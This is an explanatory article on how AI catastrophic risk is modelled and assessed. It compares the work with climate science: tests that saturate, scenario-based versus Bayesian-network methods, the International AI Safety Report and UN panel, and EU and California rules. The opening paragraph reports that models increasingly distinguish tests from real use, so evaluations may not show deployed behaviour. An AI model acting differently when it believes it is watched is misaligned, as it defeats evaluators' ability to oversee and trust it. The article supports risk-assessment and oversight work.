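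Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may not show how a model behaves in practice. Assessors therefore need different kinds of evidence, such as records of how systems behave after release or measurements of what happens inside them. Outside evaluators often can't make the internal measurements because most companies don't give them enough access to the model.

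The companies also control much of the basic data. The United Nations panel finds that AI developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. By contrast, oil companies do not run the thermometers that measure global warming, and climate scientists can compare satellites, ocean floats and weather stations run by many different countries, so it is much harder for one organisation's errors or interests to distort the result.

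Even good independent evidence about AI risk would not narrow the range of estimates for long. Climate sensitivity research from 2006 is still useful, but a new AI system can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and tests of the predecessor may provide little evidence about them.

No physical law gives a useful upper limit either. Electricity may start to restrict the largest training runs around 2030, when a single run could need about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts at the time of that estimate. But capability could keep rising even if computing power stopped growing. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the same computers could do what would have taken about 180 times as much computing power at the start. Nobody knows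 whether it will continue, and AI has no equivalent of the ice ages against which to test the highest estimates of capability.

### Tests that run out

A thermometer that worked in 1900 would still measure temperature today, but an AI test can become useless within months. Once the leading systems all score close to 100%, the test can't show which is more capable or how fast they are improving. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

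The IPCC published its last two main reports on the physical science of climate change in 2013 and 2021. An AI assessment updated that rarely would end up describing systems most people had stopped using. The workshop's participants generally thought assessors should update AI risk models after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only at fixed intervals.

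Assessors who change a test every few months can't easily tell whether the risk has changed or only the measurement. They could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, as meteorologists do when they replace an instrument. This works only if they introduce the new test while the old one still gives useful results.

### Two ways to model AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, compares two proposals for turning such measurements into risk estimates. One is the scenario-based method that SaferAI used for its models of cyberattacks. The other, by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Supporters of both methods, including Jackson and SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, wrote the comparison.

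| | Scenario-based method | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much more harm would attackers do with AI's help? | Has the risk crossed a threshold that requires action? |
| What it represents | The steps of one kind of attack at a time | Causes and defences across a whole system |
| Result | A range for annual damage | The probability of crossing the threshold |
| Main use | Finding the steps where a safeguard would help most | Deciding when to require an audit or a pause |
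| Main weakness | It covers only the chosen scenarios | It needs a great many probabilities and can't directly represent feedback loops |

Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that criminals have an AI that can write new malicious software. If criminals have one, the chance that damage will pass a stated threshold this year is 40%. Otherwise it is 5%, so the overall chance is 15.5%. Investigators then find an unusual program that they would be three times as likely to find if criminals had such an AI than if they did not. The chance that criminals have the AI rises to 56%, and the chance of passing the threshold rises to about 25%. If a regulator required an audit once that chance reached 20%, this discovery would trigger one.

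The calculation becomes unwieldy as the network grows. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. Experts could not estimate that many carefully, so the modellers would have to simplify the network or assume that some causes act separately.

The two methods address different questions, and workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models. If models with different structures give similar estimates, assessors can be more confident in those estimates. If the estimates differ, the gap shows which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different estimates of damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, which would be enough for a government choosing among the safeguards.

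*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares combining AI risk models with weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Forecasters can calculate these weights because they see the weather every day. AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to check their models against, so any weights would be a matter of judgement. Comparing the models' rankings seems safer than averaging their probabilities.

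The workshop left many other questions open:

- Modellers do not agree on which structure suits which risk, or on how much detail is worthwhile when the data are poor. A more detailed model can be less reliable if it depends on more guesses.
- Models of cyberattacks can share the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which makes them easier to compare. Biological weapons and loss of control have nothing equivalent.
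- As criminals use AI more routinely, researchers will find it harder to estimate how much harm they would have done without it. They may need controlled trials to find out.
- Nobody has agreed how to validate a model of an event that has never happened. Researchers can test parts of it, for instance by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers with a set task, but that would leave the later steps untested.
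- Companies may hide a danger if disclosing it exposes them to lawsuits. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report one in good faith.

Validation seems to be the hardest problem, because a catastrophe model cannot be fully tested unless the catastrophe happens. Better funding and agreed standards could help with most of the other problems.

### Who assesses the risk

Workshop participants also discussed whether AI needs a body like the IPCC to compare independently built models and publish an overall assessment. They worried about political pressure, since governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and some prefer low estimates of risk. AI companies and the governments that host them would have strong reasons to apply similar pressure. Most past projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* overgeneralizes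 when it states that the IPCC has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. The claim fits some earlier projections of sea-level rise better.

Two international assessments of AI already exist, and neither works quite like the IPCC. Yoshua Bengio chairs one of them, the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to include. This protects the text from government influence better than line-by-line approval would, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they have not approved.

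The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. They warn that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The report's executive summary does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs as developments arise. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that a fuller assessment will follow in 2027.

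Co-chair Maria Ressa said the UN panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule works well for central estimates but poorly for tails, because it could exclude a much worse outcome even if five of the 40 members had strong reasons to expect it. The panel could publish minority views separately, with the reasons for them, much as the IPCC did with its low-confidence range for sea level.

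The existing assessments also share contributors, so they do not independently confirm one another. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and contributed to the OECD's scenarios. The Safety Report's writers advised on those scenarios and then used them. This cooperation probably improved the work, but any agreement among the three documents may reflect largely shared evidence and judgements.

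Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the code does not define which methods qualify and that experts do not agree on this either. One company could submit a written account of how an attack might unfold and another could submit a network of a thousand probabilities, and the regulator would have no common basis for comparing them.

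One advantage of the vague wording is that the standard can rise as methods improve. Regulators could keep that flexibility and still require every developer to describe the same few scenarios, state the probability of each step and name the evidence behind it. Touzet and colleagues go further and propose that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Governments would first have to make the political choice of how much risk to accept.

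They would also have to choose a threshold for harm. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This threshold is low enough to cover accidents that people could plausibly observe and learn from, but far below a global catastrophe. If a developer reported only the chance of exceeding it, readers could not tell whether the likely toll was 60 deaths or 800 million.
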